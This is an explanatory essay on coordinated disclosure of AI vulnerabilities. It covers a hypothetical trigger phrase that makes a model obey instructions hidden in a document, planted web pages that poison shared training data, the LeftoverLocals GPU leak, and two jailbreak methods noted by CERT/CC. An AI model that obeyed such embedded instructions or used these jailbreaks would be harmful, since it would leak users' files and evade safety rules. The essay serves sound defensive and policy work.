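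A researcher then discovers a nonsense phrase that makes the original model carry out whatever instruction comes after it in a document. If a product lets the model send email, an attacker could hide the phrase in a contract, followed by an instruction to forward him other people's files.

She first records the exact file, the settings and how often the phrase works, then tests the phrase on the three derivatives listed on the hosting site. The phrase works on the contract and medical versions but not on the complaints version, perhaps because the student's training overwrote the behaviour. She keeps the student on her list because a slightly different phrase might still work.

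She first writes to the base-model developer, which has the training records and may be able to find the cause, and to CERT/CC, because she expects several vendors to be involved. CERT/CC then writes to the host and to the developers of the derivatives. The firm and the charity reply, but the student's email address no longer works. The host can put a warning on the student's page or remove the file, but neither step affects copies already downloaded.

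The products are harder to find, and the researcher doesn't know that there are twelve. Five of the makers name the model in their documentation. Three others run it on the host's servers, so the host can write to them without revealing its customers to anyone else. The last four downloaded the model without an account and have never said publicly that they use it, so nobody can write to them, and CERT/CC can't tell how many makers it has missed.

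| Day | Who hears about the flaw | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Base-model developer, CERT/CC | Reproduce the flaw and look for its cause |
| 7 | Host, legal software firm, charity | Test their own versions and identify customers |
| 14 | Eight product makers | Stop the model from sending email, or have a person approve each message |
| 45 | Everyone | The other four makers, and users of the student's version, can recognise that the flaw may affect them |

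The dates are arbitrary, but the coordinator should notify product makers early in the sequence because they can limit the damage without new weights. With a flaw in an ordinary library, the coordinator might wait until a patch is nearly ready, because product makers could do little before then. The most urgent cases are products that let the model take actions, and only their makers may know which products do.

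Notifying more organisations early makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation has an independent 2% chance of leaking the secret before day 45. If only the developer, CERT/CC, the host, the firm and the charity know, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. If the eight product makers also know, it is 1 − 0.98¹³, or about 23%. The added risk is probably worth accepting if several of the products can send email, and probably not if all eight only display summaries.

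The parties also don't have to agree about the report. Householder proposed a protocol called Vultron, then at version 0.4.0, in which each participant keeps its own record of whether it has found a report valid, accepted it for work, deferred it or closed it. The firm might reject the report because its policy excludes prompt injection, while the charity accepts it and starts work. A separate part of the protocol covers the embargo, the period during which participants agree to stay silent.

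Householder says vendors should have a public way to receive reports and coordinators must have one. He also wants recipients who can't validate a report to let the reporter add evidence before they close it. These rules are sensible for organisations that have someone to handle reports, but they don't help with the student, who published a file and moved on to other things. Householder lists a directory for coordinated disclosure only as future work.

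### When the flaw comes from shared training data

Suppose the developer traces the phrase to the training data. Someone planted web pages in which the phrase comes before an instruction and an obedient reply, and the pages ended up in a public data set. Four other developers trained models on the same data.

The list now has to include those developers and everyone who built on their work. If each of the five base models has three derivatives and twelve products, there are 15 derivatives and 60 products. The data provider also belongs near the top of the list because it can protect future models by deleting the pages, although this won't fix existing models or other people's copies of the data.

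CERT/CC should tell the five developers at about the same time. If only the first one knew, it might release new weights and explain why, which would reveal the attack on its competitors' models. With five developers involved, the attack would also be much harder to keep secret. If CERT/CC could reach the same share of fine-tuners and product makers as before, 58 organisations would know, including the provider, one shared host and CERT/CC itself. On the earlier assumption, the chance of a leak would be about 69%, so a coordinator could reasonably tell only the developers, the provider and the host, and publish sooner.

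This assumes that someone has identified the other four developers. The researcher can try the phrase on other models, but if it works, that doesn't prove the models share training data, because some attacks work on different companies' models for other reasons. Spring and colleagues expected that a flaw would be easier to connect to deployed products if it was associated with particular published models, and possibly harder if it depended on features of the training data.

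The pattern of results still helps identify whom to notify. If the phrase had worked on the contract and medical versions but not on the original, the likely source would be data that the firm and the charity both used for further training, and the base-model developer would have little to correct. If the phrase worked on nearly every language model, the flaw might be in the technique, and the list of parties to notify would have no obvious end.

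### Missing owners and missing lists

In coordinated disclosure, an owner receives the report, confirms the flaw, prepares a change and agrees on a publication date. One of the gaps the SEI team identified is that nobody does these jobs when the flaw is in a technique such as gradient descent. Spring and colleagues expected the researchers who had found the gradient descent flaw to be confused if it suddenly received a CVE ID, since it was already public and there was nobody obvious left to tell.

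There is also no list of which products use which algorithms, models or derivatives of models. For an algorithm as common as gradient descent, the list would be too long to help a coordinator choose whom to call. A register of models would be far more useful. In the invented case, it would give the coordinator twelve names instead of an unknown number of products.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, so that when a library turns out to be vulnerable, a customer can check whether the product contains it. Spring and colleagues pointed to the work on these lists as evidence that security teams were already struggling with vulnerable libraries, and expected ML algorithms to make the problem more urgent. An AI bill of materials would also list the base model and its version, any further training, the data sets and the training framework.

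In the invented case, such a list would help most on day 45. A hospital that reads the public notice could look up its software, find the medical version of the model and call the supplier. The hospital would no longer depend on the supplier noticing the announcement.

It would help much less on day 14, because CERT/CC would still be unable to find the four untraceable makers if they gave bills of materials only to their customers. A customer can use a single product's bill to check whether a flaw affects them, but a coordinator trying to find everyone affected needs a searchable collection of many companies' bills. Companies may not want to contribute. Spring and colleagues thought an objection based on intellectual property was less likely to succeed where the law gives people a strong right to an explanation, as under the EU's data protection regulation.

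The list would also have to go back far enough to include the base model's training data. If the firm never recorded that data, a product maker can name the contract version it downloaded but can't tell that the planted web pages affect its product. A model descended from a flawed one also isn't necessarily vulnerable. The phrase doesn't work on the student's version, for example, so somebody has to test each derivative and publish the result beside the list.

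Hosted models change too often for a static list. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI* that users of a hosted service may not see which version they are using, and that a flaw may be impossible to reproduce after the vendor has acted on it. Developers told the researchers that a useful report needs the model, the version, the user's location and how the user reached the model. Claude, for example, is available on a website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products. Most of the reporting systems the researchers examined asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text.

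This evidence about bills of materials is indirect but discouraging. If people reporting a specific flaw often don't supply the version, a product maker with no immediate problem may not keep an accurate record either. Longpre and colleagues left for future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning, programming interfaces or shared training data.

### Publishing attacks without notice

ML researchers have often published attacks without first warning the people who develop or use the affected models, a custom Spring and colleagues call a "zero notification paradigm". Most security communities expect researchers to tell a vendor before the public, so that it has time to prepare a fix. The SEI team considered a conflict between the two customs almost certain and declined to predict how it would end.

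The researchers' custom is easy to defend when the subject is a general technique, because there is no vendor to warn and a fix might never come. Academics are also under pressure to publish quickly and widely, and the SEI team was unsure whether they would agree to wait. Secrecy would also harm the four untraceable makers in the invented case, who can learn about the flaw only from a public notice.

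These reasons are weaker when an attack works on a particular product. If a paper includes the nonsense phrase, attackers and the legal software firm learn it on the same day, and attackers can use it before the firm has agreed on a response. The researcher could have given the firm two weeks to remove the model's access to email, with little harm to her own work. Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI advance notice, which shows that the practice is possible in machine learning too.

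Spring and colleagues gave an earlier example, OpenAI's decision to release its GPT-2 model in stages over six months. It shows that an AI developer was willing to delay publication for safety. But it is a poor example of coordinated disclosure, because OpenAI was releasing its own model, while the researcher with the nonsense phrase has to persuade several strangers to act on a flaw in their models.

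OpenSSF's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* recommends coordinated disclosure for most open-source software projects. The finder tells the maintainers, who patch the defect and notify the people downstream. This advice may be harder to apply to an open-weight model, which may have no patch and no list of people downstream. The finder should still tell the developer first, but the embargo needs a purpose other than waiting for a corrected file.

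### What remains possible when no fix arrives

Householder and Spring's 2021 model of disclosure can help define that purpose. It follows six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, someone deploys the fix, the public learns of the flaw, a method of exploiting it becomes public, and someone observes attacks.

A vendor has to know about a flaw before it can have a fix ready, and the fix has to be ready before anyone can deploy it. These three events can therefore combine in only four ways. Each of the other three events may or may not have happened, which gives eight combinations. That makes 4 × 8 = 32 possible states, the number given in CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model Introduction*.

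The following applies the model to the invented case and is not Householder and Spring's own conclusion. If no fix ever arrives, only 2 × 8 = 16 states remain, because the vendor either doesn't know about the flaw or knows and can get no further.

Householder and Spring also list twelve preferences about the order of events, roughly from most to least desirable. Six, including the top five, require a fix to be ready or deployed before something else happens, so a case without a fix can't meet them. The other six are all met if the vendor learns of the flaw first, then the public learns of it, then the method of attack becomes public, and then attacks begin. Householder explains that the method should preferably be public before attacks begin because attackers have a greater advantage when the attacks come first. This doesn't mean that anyone should publish a method.

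The researcher's choice of how to publish affects how many of the six she meets:

| How she publishes | Preferences met |
|---|---|
| A paper containing the phrase, with no warning to anyone | 3 of 6 |
| A warning to the vendors, then the paper | 5 of 6 |
| A warning to the vendors, then a public notice without the phrase, then the paper | 6 of 6 |

The figures assume that vendors notice the paper on the day it appears, that attacks start only afterwards, and that two events on the same day don't count as being in the right order. They don't measure harm, but they show that coordinated disclosure keeps some value even when there is no fix to install, and that most of the gain comes from telling the vendors first.

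The intermediate notice may achieve less than the table suggests. CERT/CC counts a method as public once others have enough detail to reproduce it. Anyone who has the weights and reads that a nonsense phrase exists can start searching for one. But if the notice is vague enough to prevent this, the four untraceable makers may not recognise their products in it.

Householder writes that a fix should be ready before the public learns of a flaw because deployers "can take no action until a fix is ready". That is too strong for this case, since a hospital can stop using the assistant, or have a person approve every email, on the day it hears about the flaw. If "safeguard ready" replaces "fix ready", some of the lost preferences apply again in a weaker form. Eight product makers can have safeguards in place before day 45, while the other four can't begin until then.

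The model can record that difference because each participant has its own path towards a fix, while all participants share the same public events. It also shows why the products need different treatment. A vendor that runs its own service can install a change without telling the public, but CERT/CC notes that a vendor that can't deploy its own fixes can only get as far as having one ready. The host could filter out the phrase for the three products on its servers, while the base-model developer can only publish new weights and ask people to use them.

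Each event in the model happens once and cannot be undone. But a safeguard may stop working when an attacker changes the phrase or a software update restores the ML model's access to email. CERT/CC now lets each deployer have its own record of whether it has installed a fix, and acknowledges that a yes or no is still a simplification. For an ML flaw, the record would need at least a date, a model version and a description of the attack the deployer tested.

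This suggests that when no fix is coming, the parties should end the embargo and publish once the product makers they can reach have safeguards in place, or on a date they set at the start, whichever comes first. Vendors often ask for more time because a patch is nearly finished, but that reason doesn't apply here, and each extra week leaves the makers who can't be traced exposed without their knowledge.

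### One report for many recipients

Participants in a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI proposed ways to make notification easier. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they called for standardised flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI, and better infrastructure for sharing information about flaws. Shayne Longpre, Lauren McIlvenny of the SEI and others set out the results in a 2025 paper. In June 2026, Longpre and a partly different group presented FLARE-AI, an open-source system that puts the ideas about reporting and sharing into practice.

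Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. The forms ranged from 7 fields (OpenAI's security form) to 53 (a form from MITRE). Three systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or planned to, although recipients said they needed this information to set priorities. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

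The finder therefore has to contact each organisation herself. To notify Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's security team and CERT/CC, she would have to fill in at least 30 required fields. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

FLARE-AI's form has six required fields and up to 30 in total. It opens with three yes-or-no questions:

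- whether the flaw has already caused harm;
- whether someone with bad intentions could use it;
- whether it involves child sexual abuse material.

The answers to the first two questions determine which further questions appear. If the reporter answers yes to the third, the form stops the submission and directs her to the proper authorities, because even possessing such evidence may be illegal. The form accepts every kind of flaw, including safety problems that a security team might reject, so reporters don't have to decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability before reporting it.

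Someone reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI can download the finished report without leaving a copy on its server, or choose recipients from a list. FLARE-AI suggests some recipients based on the report. If the reporter names a particular model, for instance, it adds the developer and relevant coordinators. The report is machine-readable, and FLARE-AI can convert it for CERT/CC, CISA and several AI incident databases.

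One route is through VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate ordinary vulnerabilities. Greg Strom, a software engineer at the SEI, worked on the connection. McIlvenny expects the connection to make it possible to check different vendors' products for a problem, since a person who finds one in a single system doesn't usually check everyone else's. If a case warrants it, CERT/CC can then assign CVE IDs and publish a note.

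In the invented case, FLARE-AI would save the researcher time on day 0. She could send one report to the base-model developer and CERT/CC, and name the derivatives she had tested. FLARE-AI wouldn't find the student or the four untraceable makers, because it can suggest only recipients it can link to the model. It also wouldn't establish whether shared data caused the flaw. Academics who reviewed the form pointed out that a reporter often can't know whether a flaw came from training data or something else, especially in a closed system.

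The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The largest groups were academics, with 14 people, and AI developers, with nine. There was no separate group for companies that build products on other people's models or for the organisations that use those products, so the people who are hardest to notify had little obvious part in designing the system. Finders wanted a short form and recipients wanted more detail, so most fields are optional and appear only when relevant.

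Some of the security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. They ran into unclear terms, questions without an "unknown" option and uploads with no space for an explanation, and the team changed the form in response. These sessions are evidence that people can complete the form. Longpre and colleagues left it to later research to test whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination.

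Zhu and colleagues launched the system on 1 July 2026 as a demo, and said that it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other recipients, a finder could produce the report and the list of addressees but had to send the report herself. Once more of the routes work, the most informative test would be to count how many affected organisations, including fine-tuners and product makers, hear about each flaw, and compare that with the number for flaws reported through a single company's form.

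## How reports have fared with the SEI and with vendors

In 2020, Spring and colleagues had few real reports about trained models to compare with their thought experiments. CERT/CC has since coordinated several cases that involve AI, and the SEI has described the first months of AISIRT, its response team for AI.

### The first months of AISIRT

The SEI launched AISIRT in August 2023, and it became fully operational in October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. Carnegie Mellon announced the team that November. Federal News Network reported that AISIRT had sponsors in the US Defense and Homeland Security departments.

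Carnegie Mellon University announced a wide remit for the team, from "commerce and lifestyle platforms" to critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine described a narrower one, covering AI systems that defence and national security organisations use or care about. Under the narrower remit, the team may never see, or learn from, a jailbreak of a shop's chatbot.

Lauren McIlvenny of the SEI explained at the RSA Conference in 2024 that AISIRT counts three kinds of problem as vulnerabilities:

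- traditional software vulnerabilities;
- adversarial machine-learning weaknesses;
- flaws that lead to joint cyber-AI attacks.

The description of the Software Engineering Institute's podcast with McIlvenny, *Best Practices and Lessons Learned in Standing Up an AISIRT* (2024), makes the same division but doesn't define a joint attack. An example might be a burglar who breaks into the warehouse's server and replaces the detector with one that ignores his jacket.

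AISIRT uses the term "weakness" for adversarial attacks, as several CERT/CC analysts had preferred in 2020, but handles them along with vulnerabilities. This determines who reviews a report, but not whether the flaw should get a CVE ID.

McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, director of the SEI's CERT Division, modelled AISIRT on an ordinary incident response team. They added machine-learning practitioners to the usual system administrators, network engineers and threat researchers, and wanted a team lead who could explain technical findings to the people affected. McIlvenny estimated that at least 20% of the structure would have to change, which suggests she expected most of it to last, though she was judging her own team after little more than six months.

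The two also presented eight lessons from those months. One was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities", and another was that AI differs from traditional IT in "several interesting ways". They had found vulnerabilities throughout AI systems, and they considered existing security processes mature enough to extend to AI. But the complexity of AI systems made triage and diagnosis harder, and the tools for finding vulnerabilities were not ready. They recommended security training designed for AI developers, and attack tests throughout development.

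Infosecurity Magazine doesn't give the number of reports or link the lessons to particular cases, so readers can't tell whether a lesson comes from one case or many. CERT/CC's published notes offer a partial check.

### A leak through graphics memory

McIlvenny and Touhill mentioned memory leaks in graphics processors (GPUs) among the threats to AI systems. CERT/CC had published a note on one such leak, LeftoverLocals, a few months before their talk.

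GPUs do most of the arithmetic for large models. A program that runs on a GPU, called a kernel, can use a small, fast area called local memory to store numbers it needs repeatedly. Some GPUs did not clear this area between kernels, so an attacker's kernel could read what another user's kernel had left there.

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) is the account by the security company that found the flaw. Its researchers used the leak to read another person's conversation with a language model in two steps:

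1. The attacker identifies the model. Each of its 33 or so layers leaves about 2.5 MB of weights in local memory, which adds up to about 80 MB for a complete pass. This is too little to rebuild the model but enough to recognise a public one, which the attacker then downloads.
2. The attacker reads the answer. The model's last layer computes *Wh*, where *W* is a matrix of about 128 MB and *h* is a list of numbers of only about 4 KB. The download supplies *W*. The whole of *h* fits in local memory, so the attacker copies it and does the multiplication himself to find the next piece of text.

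The stolen conversation had some repeated, missing and wrong words but was easy to follow. The program that reads the memory can be under ten lines long.

The researchers made the demonstration easier by replacing one of the victim's matrix multiplication routines with their own, although they said a more complicated attack would work without this change. An attacker also has to run a program on the victim's machine, and this version works only if the victim uses a model with public weights.

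An analyst can answer the usual questions about LeftoverLocals without deciding how many mistakes a model may make. The security policy is that one user's program may not read another's memory, whether the GPU is running a model or drawing a video game. Severity is also fairly easy to judge. Under CVSS version 3.1, a flaw that lets a local attacker with an ordinary account cause a high loss of confidentiality scores 5.5, or 6.5 if the analyst decides that the attack crosses into a different security authority. Both scores are "medium", which is also the rating in AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*.

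CERT/CC's part in the disclosure began on 11 September 2023, according to SC Media, and CERT/CC published its note 127 days later, on 16 January 2024. The disclosure involved seven GPU makers and the Khronos Group, which maintains some of the standards for programming GPUs. Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from the seven makers and observed the leak on devices from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. It did not observe the leak on the Imagination GPUs it tested, but Google confirmed that some Imagination GPUs were affected.

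By the day of publication, Imagination had released a fix and Qualcomm had patched some devices. Apple had fixed its newest processors, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 chip still appeared to leak data. AMD's devices remained vulnerable, and SC Media reported that mitigations would begin in March. AMD created an operating mode that stops processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears some of the GPU's memory between processes.

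The case supports the lesson about cyber vulnerabilities, and also the one about missing tools, since the researchers had to write their own test programs for several programming frameworks. It also shows that ordinary practice can be untidy. Several problems that Spring and colleagues expected with trained models appeared here in a flaw that has nothing to do with how a model learns:

- **Counting.** CERT/CC listed one ID, CVE-2023-4969, although the makers had to change their products separately. Since NVIDIA's and Arm's devices were not affected, a secure design evidently existed, and the CVE rules of the time seem to favour several IDs in that situation.
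- **Inventory.** Users can't tell whether their software uses local memory unless they inspect its low-level GPU code, which is often buried in libraries.
- **Detection.** There are very few ways to notice that somebody is stealing data through the leak. In SSVC terms, the flaw could stay at "public proof of concept" while people exploited it.
- **Temporary measures.** Programmers can make each kernel erase its local memory before it ends. But the compiler, which translates the code for the GPU, may remove the erasing step as useless, and it is hard to check whether it has.

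### Two jailbreaks and one vendor statement

CERT/CC's 2025 note on two jailbreaks is a harder test of the lesson, because the flaw is in what the models have learned to say. One jailbreak asks a chatbot to imagine a scenario, then a second scenario inside it in which the chatbot has no safety rules. The other asks how the chatbot should *not* reply to a request, then alternates between forbidden and ordinary questions. CERT/CC considered each one low in severity on its own, but was concerned that they worked on so many services.

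The note includes a statement from only one vendor, DeepSeek. The chatbot had appeared to reveal "internal parameters" and a "system prompt" (the developer's standing instructions to the model), but DeepSeek's staff examined them and decided that the model had made them up. They therefore regarded the reported problem as a traditional jailbreak "rather than an architectural-level vulnerability". CERT/CC's vendor list gives DeepSeek's status for the first jailbreak as "Not Affected", although the description above it includes DeepSeek among the affected services. A customer who read only the status would be misled, because DeepSeek disputed how the behaviour was classified, not whether it occurred.

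CERT/CC wrote in its note that it had received no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI or X. It also wrote that "various affected vendors", which it did not name, had provided statements and changed their services. The lack of a published statement is therefore weak evidence that a vendor did nothing.

| | LeftoverLocals | The two jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy at stake | Users' programs can't read each other's memory | Chatbots don't give forbidden answers |
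| Identifier | One CVE ID | CERT/CC's own number only |
| First notice to publication | 127 days | 50 days |
| Vendors' replies | Trail of Bits had no reply from Intel | CERT/CC published a statement from DeepSeek only |
| Remedy | Changes to chips, firmware and drivers | Unspecified changes to the services |

Vendors had less time to respond to the jailbreaks than to LeftoverLocals, so it's doubtful that they cooperate over leaks and ignore jailbreaks. Apple didn't reply about LeftoverLocals until 13 January 2024, three days before publication, so it would also have counted as silent if CERT/CC had published after 50 days. X had only 17 days' notice of the jailbreaks.

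Two cases also can't represent all the flaws that people find. According to Carnegie Mellon University, McIlvenny said in 2026 that many AI flaws had probably gone unreported and that people who do report one often tell a single vendor. CERT/CC may never hear of those flaws. Its published cases therefore probably overrepresent flaws that affect several companies and were found by people who know what a coordinator does.

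McIlvenny wants AI researchers to learn the existing security processes and change them where necessary. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues the opposite, that applying existing methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". It identifies three problems with no easy solution: protecting intellectual property in data and models, getting the right organisation to take responsibility for a vulnerability, and deciding what information would let others generalise from a reported incident.

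LeftoverLocals is a counterexample if the claim covers everything that endangers an AI system, because an existing coordinator handled it under existing rules. The jailbreak note gives the claim more support, because DeepSeek did not accept that it had a vulnerability and the note does not make clear which vendors did. But the paper's remedy includes an independent third party, which CERT/CC already is, so the two positions may be closer in practice than the word "doomed" suggests.

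### Vendors' written policies

Vendors use disclosure policies to tell finders which reports they will accept and sometimes what they will pay. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, a later version of their study of abuse risks, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies. They took the names from product lists in nine AI categories published by the market research company Gartner, to exclude firms that merely advertise themselves as AI companies. The sample covers the largest vendors better than it covers small firms that build on other companies' models.

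Searches on company websites, bug bounty platforms and search engines found no policy for 96 companies, or 36%, and yielded 168 documents from the rest. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws explicitly.

The researchers divided the relevant text from those 48 companies into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two of them labelled the same 100 passages independently, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

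*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of passages on which they agreed and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Their result was 0.816, which is high. One researcher then labelled the remaining passages alone.

They also counted how often policies put each type of flaw in or out of scope. Some of the results were:

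| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 | 14% |

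The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucinations, but its results section gives 14%, which matches the count of 1 of 7. For harmful output, the introduction's 45% matches the counts, but the results section gives 42% in one place.

Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks, so the 27% that accepted them were 3 vendors, or about 1% of the whole sample. If one more of the 11 had accepted jailbreaks, the share would have been 36%. The order of the categories, and especially the gap between access to data and hallucinations, is more informative than the exact percentages.

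Piao and colleagues noticed that vendors accept a flaw most readily when the policy describes it by what it violates, such as a rule about who may read a file. They exclude more flaws when the policy uses a term like "jailbreak" or describes a harm outside traditional security. The same incident can fit either description. Someone who makes an assistant forward another person's email could call it prompt injection or unauthorised access, and would probably do better to start the report with the unauthorised access.

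The researchers sorted the companies into three groups. The 46 proactive vendors say how they want to hear about AI flaws:

- Nine, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports and give detailed guidance.
- Another 29 simply add AI products or flaws to their existing lists.
- Eight, including OpenAI, direct AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing.

The 115 silent vendors accept vulnerability reports but don't mention AI in their policies. For 49 of them, the platform that hosts the policy still offers a category for AI flaws, so a finder can submit a report without knowing whether the vendor wants it.

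Of the 103 restrictive vendors, seven explicitly refused AI reports, which is under 3% of AI vendors. The researchers found no reporting channel for the other 96. The restrictive group makes up 39% of AI vendors, but that figure is not a rejection rate, because a start-up that hasn't set up a security address has not taken a position on jailbreaks.

Policies that mention AI are also better for finders in other respects. About 67% of them contain a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, compared with 18% of other policies. The researchers who compared the policies think this is probably because companies with more developed policies are also more likely to mention AI, so including a paragraph on AI wouldn't by itself add the other protections.

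### The gap between a policy and its use

A vendor may do more than its written policy promises. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, was one of the silent vendors, yet Piao and colleagues found that it had patched a flaw that let attackers run arbitrary code through prompt injection. A general promise to fix serious vulnerabilities can also cover AI flaws without naming them.

A vendor may also do less than its policy suggests. Anthropic, Google and Meta are in the group that actively encourages AI reports, but they are among the vendors from which CERT/CC had no statement on the two jailbreaks. They may have had good reasons, and they may have changed their services without saying so. Still, a finder who had read only their policies would probably have expected a reply.

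Piao and colleagues report that Boucher and others told several companies that a single invisible change to a text's encoding could disrupt their language software. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies had not implemented a fix at the time. Neither this case nor the jailbreak note shows how often vendors ignore reports, because nobody has a complete list of the reports vendors receive.

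Policies can also exclude the harms that the public notices most. Piao and colleagues compared them with about 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved companies in the sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, and misinformation another 15%. Only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about such problems. The comparison exaggerates the mismatch somewhat, because the database relies on news stories and public submissions. A chatbot's false claim about a politician is likely to make the news, while a data leak that the vendor fixes quietly probably won't appear in the database.

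The survey's record ends in August 2025, and policies change quickly. It counted 205 changes concerning AI since 2018, most of them recent. The survey also labels each company as a whole, although a company can treat two similar reports differently. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* gives a newer example from Anthropic, which runs a closed programme for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also runs an unpaid programme for jailbreaks that unlock the hacking abilities of its Claude Fable 5 model. Anyone can use that programme without signing a confidentiality agreement, and finders may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

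AI Frontiers attributes the difference more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk. The US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of its hacking abilities, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it could handle reports about hacking. The secrecy about weapons may also reflect the risk that a published jailbreak could do harm before anyone blocked it, but this can only partly explain why the two programmes differ, because the same risk applies to hacking.
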